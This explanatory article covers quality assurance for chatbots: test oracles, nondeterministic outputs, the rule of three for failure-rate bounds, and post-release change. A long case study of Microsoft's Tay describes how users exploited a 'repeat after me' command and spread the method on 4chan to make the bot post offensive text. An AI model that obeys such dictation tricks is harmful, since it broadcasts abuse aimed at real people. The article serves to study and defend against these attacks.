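# Quality assurance for chatbots: testing conversational AI before and after public release

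## What testing a chatbot involves and how a released chatbot can change

A chatbot is a program that converses with people in ordinary language. Programmers have built them since the 1960s, at first as demonstrations and later to serve customers, give advice or keep people company. Quality assurance (QA) for a chatbot means preventing, finding and correcting its faults, both before and after public release. These faults can be serious. *Multi-Level Testing of Conversational AI Systems* (Masserini, 2026) cites an Air Canada assistant that misinformed passengers and a New York City assistant that suggested illegal practices to businesses. In March 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within 16 hours of releasing it.

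### Three kinds of chatbot

Suppose a customer asks the chatbot on a ferry company's website, "Can I bring my dog on the night boat?" What happens next depends on how the chatbot produces replies, and Masserini distinguishes three ways.

A rule-based chatbot matches the user's message against patterns that a programmer wrote. The best-known example is ELIZA, a mock psychotherapist that Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966. *Evaluating Quality of Chatbots and Intelligent Conversational Agents* (Radziwill and Benton, 2017) reproduces a sample conversation in which the user types "I agree" and ELIZA replies "You say you agree ?", rephrasing the user's words without keeping track of what the user agreed to. A rule-based chatbot for a ferry company would look for the word "dog" and return the pet policy. A customer who wrote "puppy" would get nothing useful unless the programmer had included that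 word too.

A retrieval chatbot uses a machine-learning model to pick the best reply from a fixed set. For example, if the model has learned that "puppy" and "dog" appear in similar sentences, a customer who asks about bringing a puppy and one who asks about bringing a dog both get the pet policy. The chatbot can pick the wrong reply, but it cannot produce a sentence outside the set.

A generative chatbot writes each reply from scratch, piece by piece. Most new ones run on a large language model (LLM), which has learned from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. A generative chatbot might tell the customer that dogs travel in kennels on the car deck and offer to reserve one, but it might also invent a kennel fee. Retrieval and generative chatbots are both learned dialogue systems, meaning that their replies come at least partly from a model that has learned from data, so nobody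 can check their behaviour by reading a list of rules.

### From first build to live service

Developers testing a generative chatbot for a ferry company begin by writing test cases. *An Automated Testing Framework for Conversational Agents* (Atefi and Alipour, 2019) divides a test case into an input, an environment and an oracle. The input is a message such as a customer might send. The environment is the setting of the exchange, which for a voice assistant includes background noise. The oracle determines whether the reply passes. If the message asks when the last Sunday boat leaves, the oracle can be a fixed answer, 21:40, which the reply must contain. If the message asks for a refund after a storm, the oracle might be a rule (the reply must link to the refund form), a member of staff who reads the reply, or a second language model that judges it against a written standard.

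A regression test is a test that developers rerun after each change to check that what worked before still works. Developers keep every test the chatbot has passed and rerun them all when someone changes its instructions. For example, after a change meant to shorten the chatbot's replies, they might find that the replies now leave out the warning to check in half an hour early.

Next, a few colleagues spend a week trying to get the chatbot to do things it shouldn't, such as promise free tickets or reveal another passenger's booking. This is called adversarial testing, or red teaming. Each time they succeed, the developers have a fault to fix and another regression test to keep.

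The company then begins a staged rollout, opening the chatbot to one visitor in a hundred and widening access only while complaints stay rare. From that day on, staff monitor the chatbot by measuring and reviewing what it tells real customers. Monitoring usually relies on automatic filters, which raise some false alarms. In the third week, a new version starts misquoting the refund rules, so the company does a rollback, returning the live system to the previous version while it looks for the cause. A rollback works only if the company has kept the whole previous version, including the model, its instructions and the software around it.

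### Why ordinary software testing does not carry over

All of these terms except red teaming are common in software engineering, and a developer of payroll software would recognise the routine. Payroll software always gives the same output for the same input, and testers can work out beforehand what that output should be, but neither is true of a chatbot.

Testers can try only a sample of the messages a chatbot might receive, because a customer can phrase one request in any number of ways. Small differences in phrasing can change the response. Atefi and Alipour show that the 2017 version of Google Assistant correctly answered "OK Google, what time is it?" but recommended a mobile app when the user said "OK Google" twice by mistake, which few testers would have thought to try.

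The replies also vary from run to run. A language model gives each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability and then draws one. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Replies can differ even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely token and the same message should get the same reply. In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines reported in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that it had sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to one model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

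The replies differ because a server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different sum, which occasionally changes which token ranks first. In effect, the reply depends on how busy the server is. When the researchers fixed the order of addition, all 1,000 replies were identical, though the server ran more slowly.

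A single passing run is weak evidence that a chatbot works. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, point out that a test can pass in one run and fail in the next with no change to the system, and that developers may then be unable to tell a real defect from random variation in sampling. Outputs can also vary without being wrong. In the experiments of *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote between 6 and 11 different versions of the code per experiment at temperature zero, all of them correct. It is therefore sensible to run each test several times and record how often it passes.

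A test also needs an oracle, a way to decide whether a reply passes. Many replies to the refund question would be acceptable, so comparing the reply with a model answer word for word would fail most of the good ones. Atefi and Alipour's prototype instead compares meanings by averaging numerical representations of the words in each sentence, and it passes the reply if the two averages are similar enough. This method can match "hi" with "hello", but it would probably struggle to distinguish an alarm for six o'clock from one for seven.

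Metamorphic testing does not need a model answer. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. For instance, paraphrasing a question should not change the answer. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, reports about 560,000 such tests on three language models, with an average failure rate of 18%. His group then checked 937 of the reported failures by hand and found that only about 62% were real. In the other cases, for example, the paraphrase had changed the question's meaning, or the software had marked two acceptable answers as different. The automated checks therefore need testing too.

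Some faults appear only after many turns. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took tasks that models handled well in a single message and had a simulated user reveal them bit by bit. In one problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the simulated user mentioned the melting only at the end. Performance fell by 39% on average across 15 models and six kinds of task. The models tended to guess the missing details early, offer a full solution too soon, and then stick to it. Laban's team has since repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, and the drop shrank only to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*.

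Over a long conversation, a chatbot's replies can become less accurate while still reading well, so testers may miss the errors. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, had models keep track of budgets and stock over 100 turns, with questions that stayed equally hard. Accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within twenty turns, while measures of consistency and coherence fell far less. The models were small or old, so the figures may not hold for current ones. Replies can also become less safe. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, found that three open-weight models gave safe first replies to a harmful request 85 to 100% of the time, but only 15 to 44% of the time by the fifty-first reply to a persistent simulated user.

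### How much a clean run of tests proves

Since testers can only sample, they need to know what a sample without failures is worth. Suppose the ferry chatbot fails on a fraction p of messages, and each test is an independent draw from those same messages. One test comes out clean with probability 1 − p, and n tests all come out clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a long clean run would be very unlikely. By convention, statisticians draw the line where the chance of a clean run drops to 5%:

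(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. If n independent tests show no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The rule has been used in medicine for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, presented it to surgeons who were reporting operations with no deaths or complications, and described it as valid for more than 30 patients.

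For the ferry company, 3,000 clean tests give an upper bound on the failure rate of 3/3,000, or 0.1%. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives the expected number of failures as the number of messages times the failure rate. At a rate of 0.1%, 10 million messages would produce an expected 10,000 failures. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the tests cannot rule out 10,000 failures. To lower the bound to ten failures in 10 million messages, the company would need three million clean tests.

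Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this arithmetic to public safety tests. If a fault occurs once in a hundred messages, 299 tests have less than a 5% chance of missing it, and most public test sets are larger than that. But if a fault occurs once in a thousand messages, a set of 520 prompts will miss it 59% of the time.

The rule also requires the tests to be independent, and they rarely are, because testers write them in families from a common template. Under the standard correction, which Kaur gives, the tester divides the number of tests by 1.9 if each family has ten prompts with a modest correlation of 0.1 between them. The company's 3,000 tests then count as roughly 1,600 independent ones, and the bound nearly doubles. Published results often omit the information needed for this correction. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic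 AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that a reported 0% with no denominator or rounding convention does not even establish that the count was exactly zero.

A bigger difficulty is that the bound holds only for messages like the ones in the test. If a chatbot fails whenever a customer writes in rhyme, and no test message rhymes, even three million clean tests put no limit on the failure rate among customers, because that rate depends on how many of them write in rhyme. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real messages from chatbot users and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. That comparison covers ordinary users, whose messages differ from the test set by accident. Hostile users deliberately look for messages that make the chatbot fail, then repeat and share them, so a fault that random testing would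 almost never find could occur thousands of times in an afternoon.

Adversarial testing brings some of that behaviour into the laboratory, but Kaur counts a hundred messages from an expert as one trial if each message is shaped by the last reply. How informative that trial is depends on how well it separates unsafe chatbots from acceptable ones. If, for example, a red team breaks an unsafe chatbot 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time, then its failure to break the ferry chatbot cuts the odds that the chatbot is unsafe to a ninth of what they were (0.1 divided by 0.9). If the team would also break 85% of acceptable chatbots, the same failure lowers the odds by only a third. The company therefore needs both rates to interpret the result. It can measure the team's success rate against unsafe chatbots by testing the team on a model with a known fault, though according to Kaur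 almost no laboratory reports that figure. The rate against acceptable chatbots is harder to estimate because it requires a model that really is acceptable.

### How a released chatbot can change

Even a well-founded bound applies to only one version of a chatbot, and the version in use may change. The operator can modify it, it can store memories of its users, developers can retrain it in batches, or it can learn online. People loosely call all of these learning. Strictly, a chatbot learns only when data alter its model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Only batch retraining and online learning do this to the chatbot's own model.

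The most familiar changes are those made by the operator. The ferry company might switch to a newer model, reword the prompt (the standing instructions that go to the model with every conversation), or update the timetable database. A test result applies only to the combination of parts that was tested, so Terragni advises rerunning the tests whenever the model, the prompt or the setting changes, and watching whether the failure rate moves. The company can do this only if it knows about the change. If it rents its model, the supplier may change the model without the company knowing, and Şenol notes that the behaviour of commercial models does drift.

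With stored memory, the software saves notes about a customer, such as the dog and a preference for morning sailings, and adds them to later conversations. This changes the input but not the parameters. The tester asked about refunds with no notes loaded, so last week's pass still holds for a new customer but may not hold for one with a year of notes. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that in systems which carry information forward, risk can build up over many interactions and be missed by any test that examines a single moment. The company could cover some of this risk by running its tests with invented customer histories loaded.

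In batch retraining, developers collect conversations for several weeks, train a new version on them, and test it before release. The model doesn't change between releases, so its test results remain valid until the next version, when developers have to repeat the regression tests. Hostile conversations can get into the training data, but staff have time to filter them out and a chance to catch the damage before it affects customers.

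Online learning removes that pause. The chatbot updates itself from incoming messages while people are using it, so last week's test was run on a version without the training its users have supplied since. A staged rollout offers less protection than usual, because different users shape the chatbot from one week to the next. Rollback is also less effective. The company can restore last week's parameters, but unless it also switches off the learning, the restored chatbot will go back to learning from the same people.

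## Tay, March 2016: what failed and what was blamed

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter and two messaging services, Kik and GroupMe, on 23 March 2016, and later withdrew it. Two people who went through its tweets that week concluded that the worst of them had little to do with Tay learning from users. People still usually tell the story as a warning about online learning, in which some users taught Tay to be racist. The cause matters for QA because a test that would catch one cause might miss another completely.

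### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Microsoft meant Tay to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24 and to help its researchers study conversation. On Tay's official website, Microsoft told users that "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" (quoted in Snopes, 2016). Tay was the American counterpart of XiaoIce, a chatbot that about 40 million people were using in China, according to Microsoft's *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016). Tay could tell jokes, share horoscopes and comment on selfies. Neff and Nagy (2016) report in *Talking to Bots* that Microsoft trained it partly on the repartee of improvisational comedians.

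The most detailed account of the day comes from the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016), where Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science at George Mason University, pieced it together from tweets and forum posts. At 11:00 a discussion of Tay opened on /pol/, a board of the anonymous forum 4chan whose users enjoy provoking people. For nearly six hours they goaded Tay more or less at random, and nothing they wrote suggested that they knew how it worked. At about 16:50 a Twitter user discovered by chance that if someone wrote "repeat after me", Tay would tweet whatever that person wrote next. Five minutes later another user posted instructions on 4chan, with a working example.

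Tay's tweets that day praised Hitler, attacked Jews and feminists, and abused Zoe Quinn, a game designer whom online harassers had already been targeting. Microsoft took Tay offline within 16 hours of the launch. By then it had posted over 96,000 tweets, as MIT Technology Review reported, which is an average of about 100 a minute.

On 30 March Tay came back by accident. Fortune (2016) reported that it tweeted "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second, to itself and to several other accounts, and filled the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. Then it stopped, and Microsoft made the account private. The company said this happened during testing. The message reads like a canned reply to someone who writes too often, so Tay may have been answering its own tweets. Microsoft had evidently let a test reach the live account and set no effective limit on how fast the program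 could post. Both are ordinary faults of release practice, and this time it took no attack by users to expose them. The company never relaunched Tay, and in December it released a successor called Zo.

### Microsoft's explanation

Microsoft's explanation changed within two days. *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) reported the company's first statement, which attributed the offensive replies to Tay's learning. Another emailed statement blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". On 25 March Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, published an apology that attributed the replies to "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" that exploited one vulnerability, which he did not identify.

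Lee also wrote that Microsoft had built "a lot of filtering" into Tay, run user studies with varied groups of people, and stress-tested it under a range of conditions. Once the team was comfortable with the results, it chose Twitter as the obvious place to reach a much larger group of users. Lee wrote that the team had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack".

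Tay seems to have had some filtering. Thomas found a prepared reply about Gamergate, a harassment campaign against women in the games industry. Users who asked about Eric Garner, whom New York police killed in 2014, also got safe, canned answers. But Spokane Public Radio's *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* (2016) reported that developers usually teach chatbots not to repeat certain words, and that Tay apparently had no such safeguard. Both accounts could be true if Microsoft scripted replies for a few sensitive topics but put no general filter on Tay's posts.

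The stress tests are harder to judge. Lee wrote that the tests' specific aim was to make talking to Tay a positive experience, which sounds more like checking that friendly users would enjoy it than finding out what hostile users could do. He described no step between the user studies and release to all of Twitter, so there seems to have been no staged rollout.

Nobody outside Microsoft can settle what went wrong, because the company never published Tay's code, test records or conversation logs. Deletions also left the public record incomplete. According to Neff and Nagy, the account had about 93,000 tweets by the end of April, some 3,000 fewer than on the first day. The missing tweets probably include the offensive ones that Microsoft removed, which an investigator would most want to read. Many of the surviving examples are screenshots from the people who provoked Tay, who chose what to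 show.

### Text that users dictated

The repeat command probably produced most of the worst tweets. In flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016), the security blogger Davi Ottenheimer describes how people used it. A user wrote "repeat after me", Tay replied that it would do its best, the user wrote something offensive, and Tay posted it word for word. The user then took a screenshot of only the last tweet, so that Tay seemed to have come up with it.

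Ottenheimer wrote that he had analysed tens of thousands of tweets and that the cause was almost always dictation. He gave no count and published only a small sample, which he called non-random, so readers cannot check the "almost always". The Verge had also searched the account, and its article, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, reported that many of the nastiest tweets copied users' words, while some of the odder ones came unprompted.

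It is less clear how the command got into Tay. Thomas thought it too much like an order to have come from a system built for chat. He guessed that a programmer had added it early on, when only the developers were talking to Tay and wanted a quick way to feed it text. In a follow-up, Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), he proposed ALICE as a possible source. ALICE is a free chatbot that runs on hand-written rules, which other developers can copy and modify, and one published set of these rules had entries for both "repeat after me" and "repeat this". When Thomas tried the phrases on a working copy of ALICE, "repeat this" made it echo his words, but "repeat after me" got only three dots. He inferred that Microsoft had used ALICE or something like it and had left the rule in.

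The evidence is weaker than the title suggests. The working copy did not echo when given the phrase that worked on Tay, and any programmer could have written such a rule from scratch. Ottenheimer nevertheless called the analysis "scientific proof". The two men are also not independent witnesses, because Ottenheimer's tweets led Thomas to the command. Thomas was more careful about his own work, writing that he had seen no code, test results or procedures and that he might be wrong.

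### Sentences built from existing data

Some of Tay's offensive tweets had no command before them. In the best-known case, a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay replied that "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". IEEE Spectrum's history of the case, also in the AI Incident Database, cites this tweet as proof that Tay had absorbed the trolls' language and was repeating it unprompted. Thomas, however, thought it looked like typical output from a program that links related terms from a large body of text. He suggested that if asked whether Gervais was a Christian, Tay might have answered that Gervais learned religion from Jesus, the inventor of Christianity.

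Thomas's reading fits the sentence better. The trolls mostly dictated slogans and insults, and nobody has produced a message in which a user told Tay that Hitler invented atheism. People had been arguing online about Hitler and atheism for years before Tay, so a program trained on public text could easily have connected the two.

Tay could also offend with words that are harmless in themselves. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, it replied, "It was made up". Neff and Nagy explain that XiaoIce and Tay could store conversations, search them for similar situations, and rank the possible answers. If Tay worked that way here, it may have denied the Holocaust by reusing a phrase that suits many questions about rumours, which would not require any racist text in its data.

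The contents of Tay's training data are unknown. According to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*, Microsoft described the data only as "public data" that it had anonymised. One commentary that Thomas lists, "TayAndYou - toxic before human contact", blamed poor filtering of the training text, which included tweets. On that view, Tay would have produced some offensive replies even if every user had been polite.

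### Learning from users on the day

The popular explanation, that users taught Tay to be racist within hours, has the weakest evidence. Microsoft encouraged this explanation with the promise on Tay's website and its first statement. Walker (2016), in *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi*, argued that Tay picked up racist remarks and reused them with other people. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Trust Case Study 1* (2025) gives what looks like an example. One user tweeted to Tay that Jews were probably behind the 11 September 2001 attacks, and Tay soon tweeted that they were.

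But a chatbot that builds replies from the message it has just received will return an accusation to the accuser without learning anything, much as ELIZA returned "I agree". The tweet would be evidence of learning if Tay had made the accusation later, to someone who had not raised the subject.

Thomas at first believed that learning had played a part. His original post said that Tay's language system reused and recombined dictated text, so every use of the command also poisoned later replies. He withdrew this claim in an update because he had searched for cases of Tay reusing dictated text and found none. He also noted that Tay had not visibly changed during nearly six hours of trolling before anyone found the command. This evidence casts doubt on the learning explanation but doesn't rule it out, since he could see only public tweets, not Tay's internal records.

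The developers of two other chatbots had better evidence, because they could trace their bots' language to particular people. Anthony Garvan's *Bot or Not?*, a 2014 game in which players guessed whether they were talking to a person or a program, reused phrases from earlier conversations. According to NDTV, Garvan tested it after it had become popular, typed "Hi!", and got a racial slur in reply. He found that a handful of people had flooded the bot with racist messages. Thomas quotes another developer's forum comment about a chatbot that began making racist remarks about Asians a day or two after it went live. The developer used the logs to trace the remarks to one particularly vitriolic user. Nobody has published such a trace for Tay, and only Microsoft would have the logs to make one.

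Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, doubted that "learning" was the right word. In MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft's Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016), he described Tay as recording, slicing and reassembling strings of words. If that is all Tay did, the process was closer to storing memories than to online learning in the strict sense. Microsoft could then have repaired Tay by deleting the bad phrases, but if users had altered the model's parameters, the company would have had to go back to an older version.

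### What the critics blamed

Soon after the shutdown, design researcher Caroline Sinders published an essay called "Microsoft's Tay is an Example of Bad Design", whose subtitle stressed the importance of both interaction design and QA. She pointed out that Microsoft had scripted safe answers for only a few topics. The company had evidently foreseen that some subjects were dangerous but left most of them open. She also argued that anyone who puts a chatbot on Twitter should expect abuse, given the site's history of harassment, especially of women, and that the designer is at fault if users can teach a bot to be racist. Neff and Nagy quote her as saying that such problems "are not bugs; they are features".

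Two weeks later Sinders discussed Tay with three bot-makers for Autostraddle. She said a bot inside a website is very different from one on a platform full of people, where it can tag them and draw them in. She recalled a design class where the teacher made students list all the ways each proposal could fail or be misused. Quinn had made much the same point on the day, when she tweeted that designers who don't ask how their product could hurt someone have failed.

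Sinders's argument holds whether users dictated the tweets or taught them to Tay, because she blames Microsoft for making either possible. But it is less useful to testers, since "expect abuse" doesn't specify what to type. The comparison with XiaoIce partly supports her argument. Neff and Nagy note that functionally similar code had worked well on Chinese social networks, which they describe as less public than Twitter. But the language and the users were different too, so the comparison cannot show how much the platform mattered.

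Thomas thought the root cause was poor software QA rather than a failure to test against trolls. Microsoft's apology implied that the team had not thought of a particular attack. Thomas replied that the team had shipped a feature it should have known about, and that nobody needed to think like a troll to find it. He suspected that the project had no dedicated QA engineers because it came out of a research division, but he had no evidence. Ottenheimer made a similar case in security terms, calling the command a backdoor, meaning a way in that the developers had left unguarded. He compared Tay to a shop's card reader that still accepts the test cards its engineers used.

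Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, objected to Microsoft's releasing Tay as if it were ordinary software. An ordinary program's code stops changing when the company releases it, and some group of people understands it well enough to trace an error to its cause. They use the term "learning software" for any program that changes itself in response to its interactions. Nobody can understand such a program as well, so its developers should assume that it will do things they did not foresee. The three ethicists argue that not knowing what it will do is no excuse, and that developers who release it to the public take on an extra burden of care.

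They want developers to begin the learning in a controlled setting that encourages good behaviour and isolates bad behaviour. They also call for better laws and something like the university boards that review experiments on human subjects, which they think would probably have objected to Tay. Developers should be open about what they do not know, and should test and filter more, and wait longer before release, than they would with other software. They point to Candid as a more responsible way of studying conversation. This social media platform used learning software to score people's posts and hold back the worst, but the software never wrote anything that the public saw.

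This argument assumes that learning caused the trouble. If users dictated the worst tweets, a chatbot that had never learned anything would have posted them too, and critics could condemn Microsoft without proposing an extra duty for learning software. Miller and colleagues' criticism of the monitoring does not depend on learning, however. They regard human monitoring as the minimum during the first 24 hours, and they say it is unclear how closely Microsoft was watching. They also ask whether the company withdrew Tay because of the tweets or because of the outcry about them.

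To study how users saw Tay, Neff and Nagy collected 1,000 tweets about it, each from a different user, posted between 23 March and 6 April 2016. Some users treated Tay as a victim, a naive creature whose behaviour reflected society. Others treated it as a threat and compared it to Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. Neff and Nagy found neither view satisfactory and proposed the term "symbiotic agency" for behaviour that a program and its users produce together. They say they are not trying to explain why Tay became antisocial, so their study cannot show which of the other diagnoses is right. Its lesson for testers is that people tried out what they imagined Tay could do, most of which a test plan covering only jokes, horoscopes and selfies would have missed.

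### Whether Microsoft could have foreseen it

In his apology, Lee wrote that Microsoft could not "fully predict all possible human interactive misuses without learning from mistakes", and that improving such systems often requires public trials. People who already ran Twitter bots were not persuaded. The journalist Sarah Jeong interviewed several of them for the magazine Motherboard. Rob Dubbin, who ran the bot Olivia Taters, told her that it replied only to people who followed it and had therefore agreed to hear from a bot. He kept adjusting its filters because some of its offensive tweets got past them, and he deleted those by hand. According to Boing Boing (2016), which quoted part of Jeong's article, he was shocked that anyone would let a program tweet thousands of times an hour and expect not to regret it.

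Tay replied to people who did not follow it. The programmer and poet Allison Parrish, whom Exolymph quotes, got an unrequested reply after she shared a tweet that mentioned Tay's account. She considered the reply a breach of Twitter's rules for automated accounts and blocked Tay before its worst tweets appeared.

Tay also had a close precedent in a 2015 Coca-Cola campaign that automatically turned unpleasant tweets into cheerful pictures made of text. As NDTV recounts, staff at the website Gawker first got the company's account to publish a white-supremacist slogan in the shape of a balloon dog. They then built a bot that fed it passages from Hitler's *Mein Kampf*, and Coca-Cola published several before ending the campaign. The campaign involved no learning, but it let strangers put words on Coca-Cola's account, as the repeat command did on Tay's a year later.

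Some bot-makers agreed with Microsoft that testing has limits. Alex Champandard, who ran a bot that painted pictures, said in Popular Science's *Here's How We Prevent The Next Racist Chatbot* that most reply bots are vulnerable to politically motivated attacks and will remain so, even if such attacks succeed only 0.05% of the time. At Tay's volume, that would still be 48 tweets a day. Parrish said in the Autostraddle discussion that no program can produce harmless language all the time, because the harm in an insult or a threat comes from intention and context, and a program has little but the words to work with. She concluded that nobody should release a bot as open-ended as Tay and then leave it to run.

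Microsoft was right that no test before release can cover everything users will try. But a public trial can begin with only some of Twitter's users. The repeat command was also a poor example of a problem nobody could foresee, because if it was a rule, somebody at Microsoft or in the project it borrowed from had written it.

### Which tweets each safeguard would have stopped

One way to judge the diagnoses is to ask what each safeguard available in 2016 would have done about the offensive tweets. The last column of the table covers material Tay may have learned from users that day, though nobody has shown that it learned any.

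| Safeguard | Dictated text | Sentences built from existing data | Material learned that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature review | All of it, if the command was a rule | None | None |
| Hostile testers | Probably most | Some | Some, if learning was on during the tests |
| Output filter | Only tweets with listed words | The Gervais reply, if "Hitler" was listed | Only tweets with listed words |
| Small rollout | Less of it, at least at first | Fewer | Less, with fewer people to learn from |
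| Live monitoring with a stop switch | Most of it | Those after the stop | Most of it |

A feature review takes the least work of these. Someone lists every command the program obeys and asks why it is there. If Thomas was right about the rule, an afternoon's review might have removed the source of most of the worst tweets, but it would have missed the problem if Tay's echoing came from its language system instead.

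Hostile testers could have found the command in either case. The 4chan crowd and other users needed nearly six hours of random attempts to find it, and a test team would have had far fewer people. But a tester who knew older chatbots would have had a head start. One of Thomas's readers remembered exploiting rule-based, ALICE-type bots in the late 1990s to flood chatrooms with text. Testers could also have asked Tay about the Holocaust, which nobody would have done while reviewing a list of features.

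An output filter would have caught the crudest material. Ingram reported that Azeem Azhar, a technology commentator, recommended a blacklist along with a narrower range of replies. But a list of slurs would not stop "It was made up", or the white-supremacist slogan that Tay repeated on request, because every word in them is ordinary. Filters work better when the developer knows exactly what to exclude. Darius Kazemi, another of the bot-makers in the Autostraddle discussion, ran a bot that made jokes by swapping the subjects of two news headlines. He noticed that some followers enjoyed jokes that put a man in a dress, which he thought were transphobic. He used a database of first names to estimate the gender of each subject, and had the bot discard any joke that swapped a man for a woman or the reverse. This filter solved one narrow problem, which he had discovered only by watching the bot's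 posts.

A small rollout would have limited the damage. If Microsoft had opened Tay to one user in a hundred and they had used it at the same rate, it would have posted about 960 tweets instead of 96,000. The person who found the command would probably not have been among those users, but that would have helped only if someone else had found it before the wider release, because a small rollout does not remove a fault. Dubbin's rule of replying only to followers would have spared people like Parrish, but determined trolls could still have got through by following Tay.

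Monitoring could have made a large difference even if every earlier safeguard had failed. According to the times Thomas gives, Tay had been running for at least nearly six hours when the instructions appeared on 4chan, so it may have had up to ten of its 16 hours left. At its average rate, Tay would have posted about 60,000 tweets in ten hours. Someone with the authority to switch it off could have cut this to an hour's worth or less. According to MIT Technology Review, Microsoft was reportedly deleting offensive tweets. If its staff began doing so while Tay was still posting, they had seen the problem and left Tay running.

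Miller and colleagues go further and say that monitoring would have kept all the offensive tweets from the public. That is true only if people approve each tweet before it appears. One person using Dubbin's slow, hands-on approach could not have kept up with Tay, but Microsoft had more than one person. At 100 tweets a minute and five seconds per tweet, nine reviewers could have handled the average load. Reviewing every tweet permanently would be expensive, but Microsoft needed to do it only for the first day or two, until it knew how people would treat Tay.

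Sinders and Thomas were therefore right that design and testing were decisive, if that includes how Microsoft released and supervised Tay. Ordinary precautions would have prevented most of the dictated tweets or stopped them early. Thomas also made the narrower claim that the root cause was one feature that QA should have removed. That claim depends on his inference that the command was a rule, and it explains only the tweets that users dictated. Without the command, Tay would still have denied the Holocaust when someone asked about it, and Microsoft would probably still have had to withdraw it, though perhaps not within 16 hours.

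## Scripted tests for task chatbots, 2017 to 2026

Task chatbots do specific jobs, such as booking appointments or converting currencies, and their developers must list everything a chatbot can do before it can work. Since 2017, researchers and companies have built tools that test these chatbots with scripted conversations. The tests are good at showing that a feature has disappeared, but much worse at catching a wrong detail in a reply or a fault that appears several turns into a conversation.

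### How a task chatbot works

*Automated Testing of Task-based Chatbots* (Clerissi, Micucci and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a chatbot that books appointments for services such as a driving licence. Its developers first list intents, the goals a user may have, such as making an appointment. For each intent they write training utterances, or sample phrases, such as "Driver license for next monday". A machine-learning model learns from these phrases to match new messages to intents, so it should still identify the right intent when a user words the request differently.

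The developers also define entities, the kinds of data the chatbot can recognise. In the sample phrase, "Driver license" is a service and "next monday" is a date. The chatbot stores both values in variables called parameters or slots. If the user leaves out the date, the chatbot asks "On which date?", a step called slot filling.

Each intent triggers one or more actions, which can be fixed replies or code, such as code that creates an event in Google Calendar. When a message matches no intent well enough, the chatbot uses its fallback and asks the user to rephrase. Most developers build these chatbots on a platform such as Google's Dialogflow, Amazon Lex or the open-source Rasa, which keeps the intents, phrases and replies in files that a testing tool can read.

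### A test for booking an appointment

Botium, which dates from 2018, is the most widely used tool for testing task chatbots. A Botium test is a script that lists the messages to send, the replies to accept and, optionally, the intent each message should activate. The table shows the test that Clerissi, Micucci and colleagues give for the appointment chatbot.

| Intent that must be activated | What Botium sends | Replies that pass |
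|---|---|---|
| Welcome | "Hi", "Hello there" or another listed greeting | "Hello, how can I help you?" |
| Make Appointment | "Driver license for next monday" | "Ok, anything else?" |
| Done | A phrase meaning that nothing more is needed | A confirmation that gives the service and the date |

Botium sends a greeting, then checks whether the reply matches an accepted one and whether the chatbot activated the expected intent. If either check fails, the test fails. Otherwise Botium goes on to the booking request. A tester can leave out either check, but if a script has neither, every reply passes.

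Botium tries every combination of the phrases listed in a script. A short script with five greetings, ten ways to ask for an appointment and four ways to finish becomes 200 conversations. *Testing Conversational AI*, Botium's own guide, estimates that a medium-sized chatbot needs more than 100,000 test phrases.

All 200 conversations can pass even if the chatbot never adds a booking to the calendar, because a test of replies and intents checks only the confirmation the user sees. To verify the booking itself, the tester has to add a step that checks the calendar, which Botium also supports.

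### Tools that write the tests

Testers can write these scripts by hand. Botium's guide suggests drawing the conversation as a flow chart and turning each path from top to bottom into a test. That takes a long time for a large chatbot, so researchers have tried to automate it. *Bottester* (Vasconcelos, Candello and colleagues, 2017) proposed using simulated users, and several other methods followed.

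Botium can generate tests from a chatbot's files, without running the chatbot, by combining the training utterances with the replies it finds there. These tests use the same phrases the chatbot learned from, so they don't check how it handles new wording. Charm, a tool from 2020, makes the tests harder by changing the phrases, for example by swapping in synonyms or translating a sentence into another language and back.

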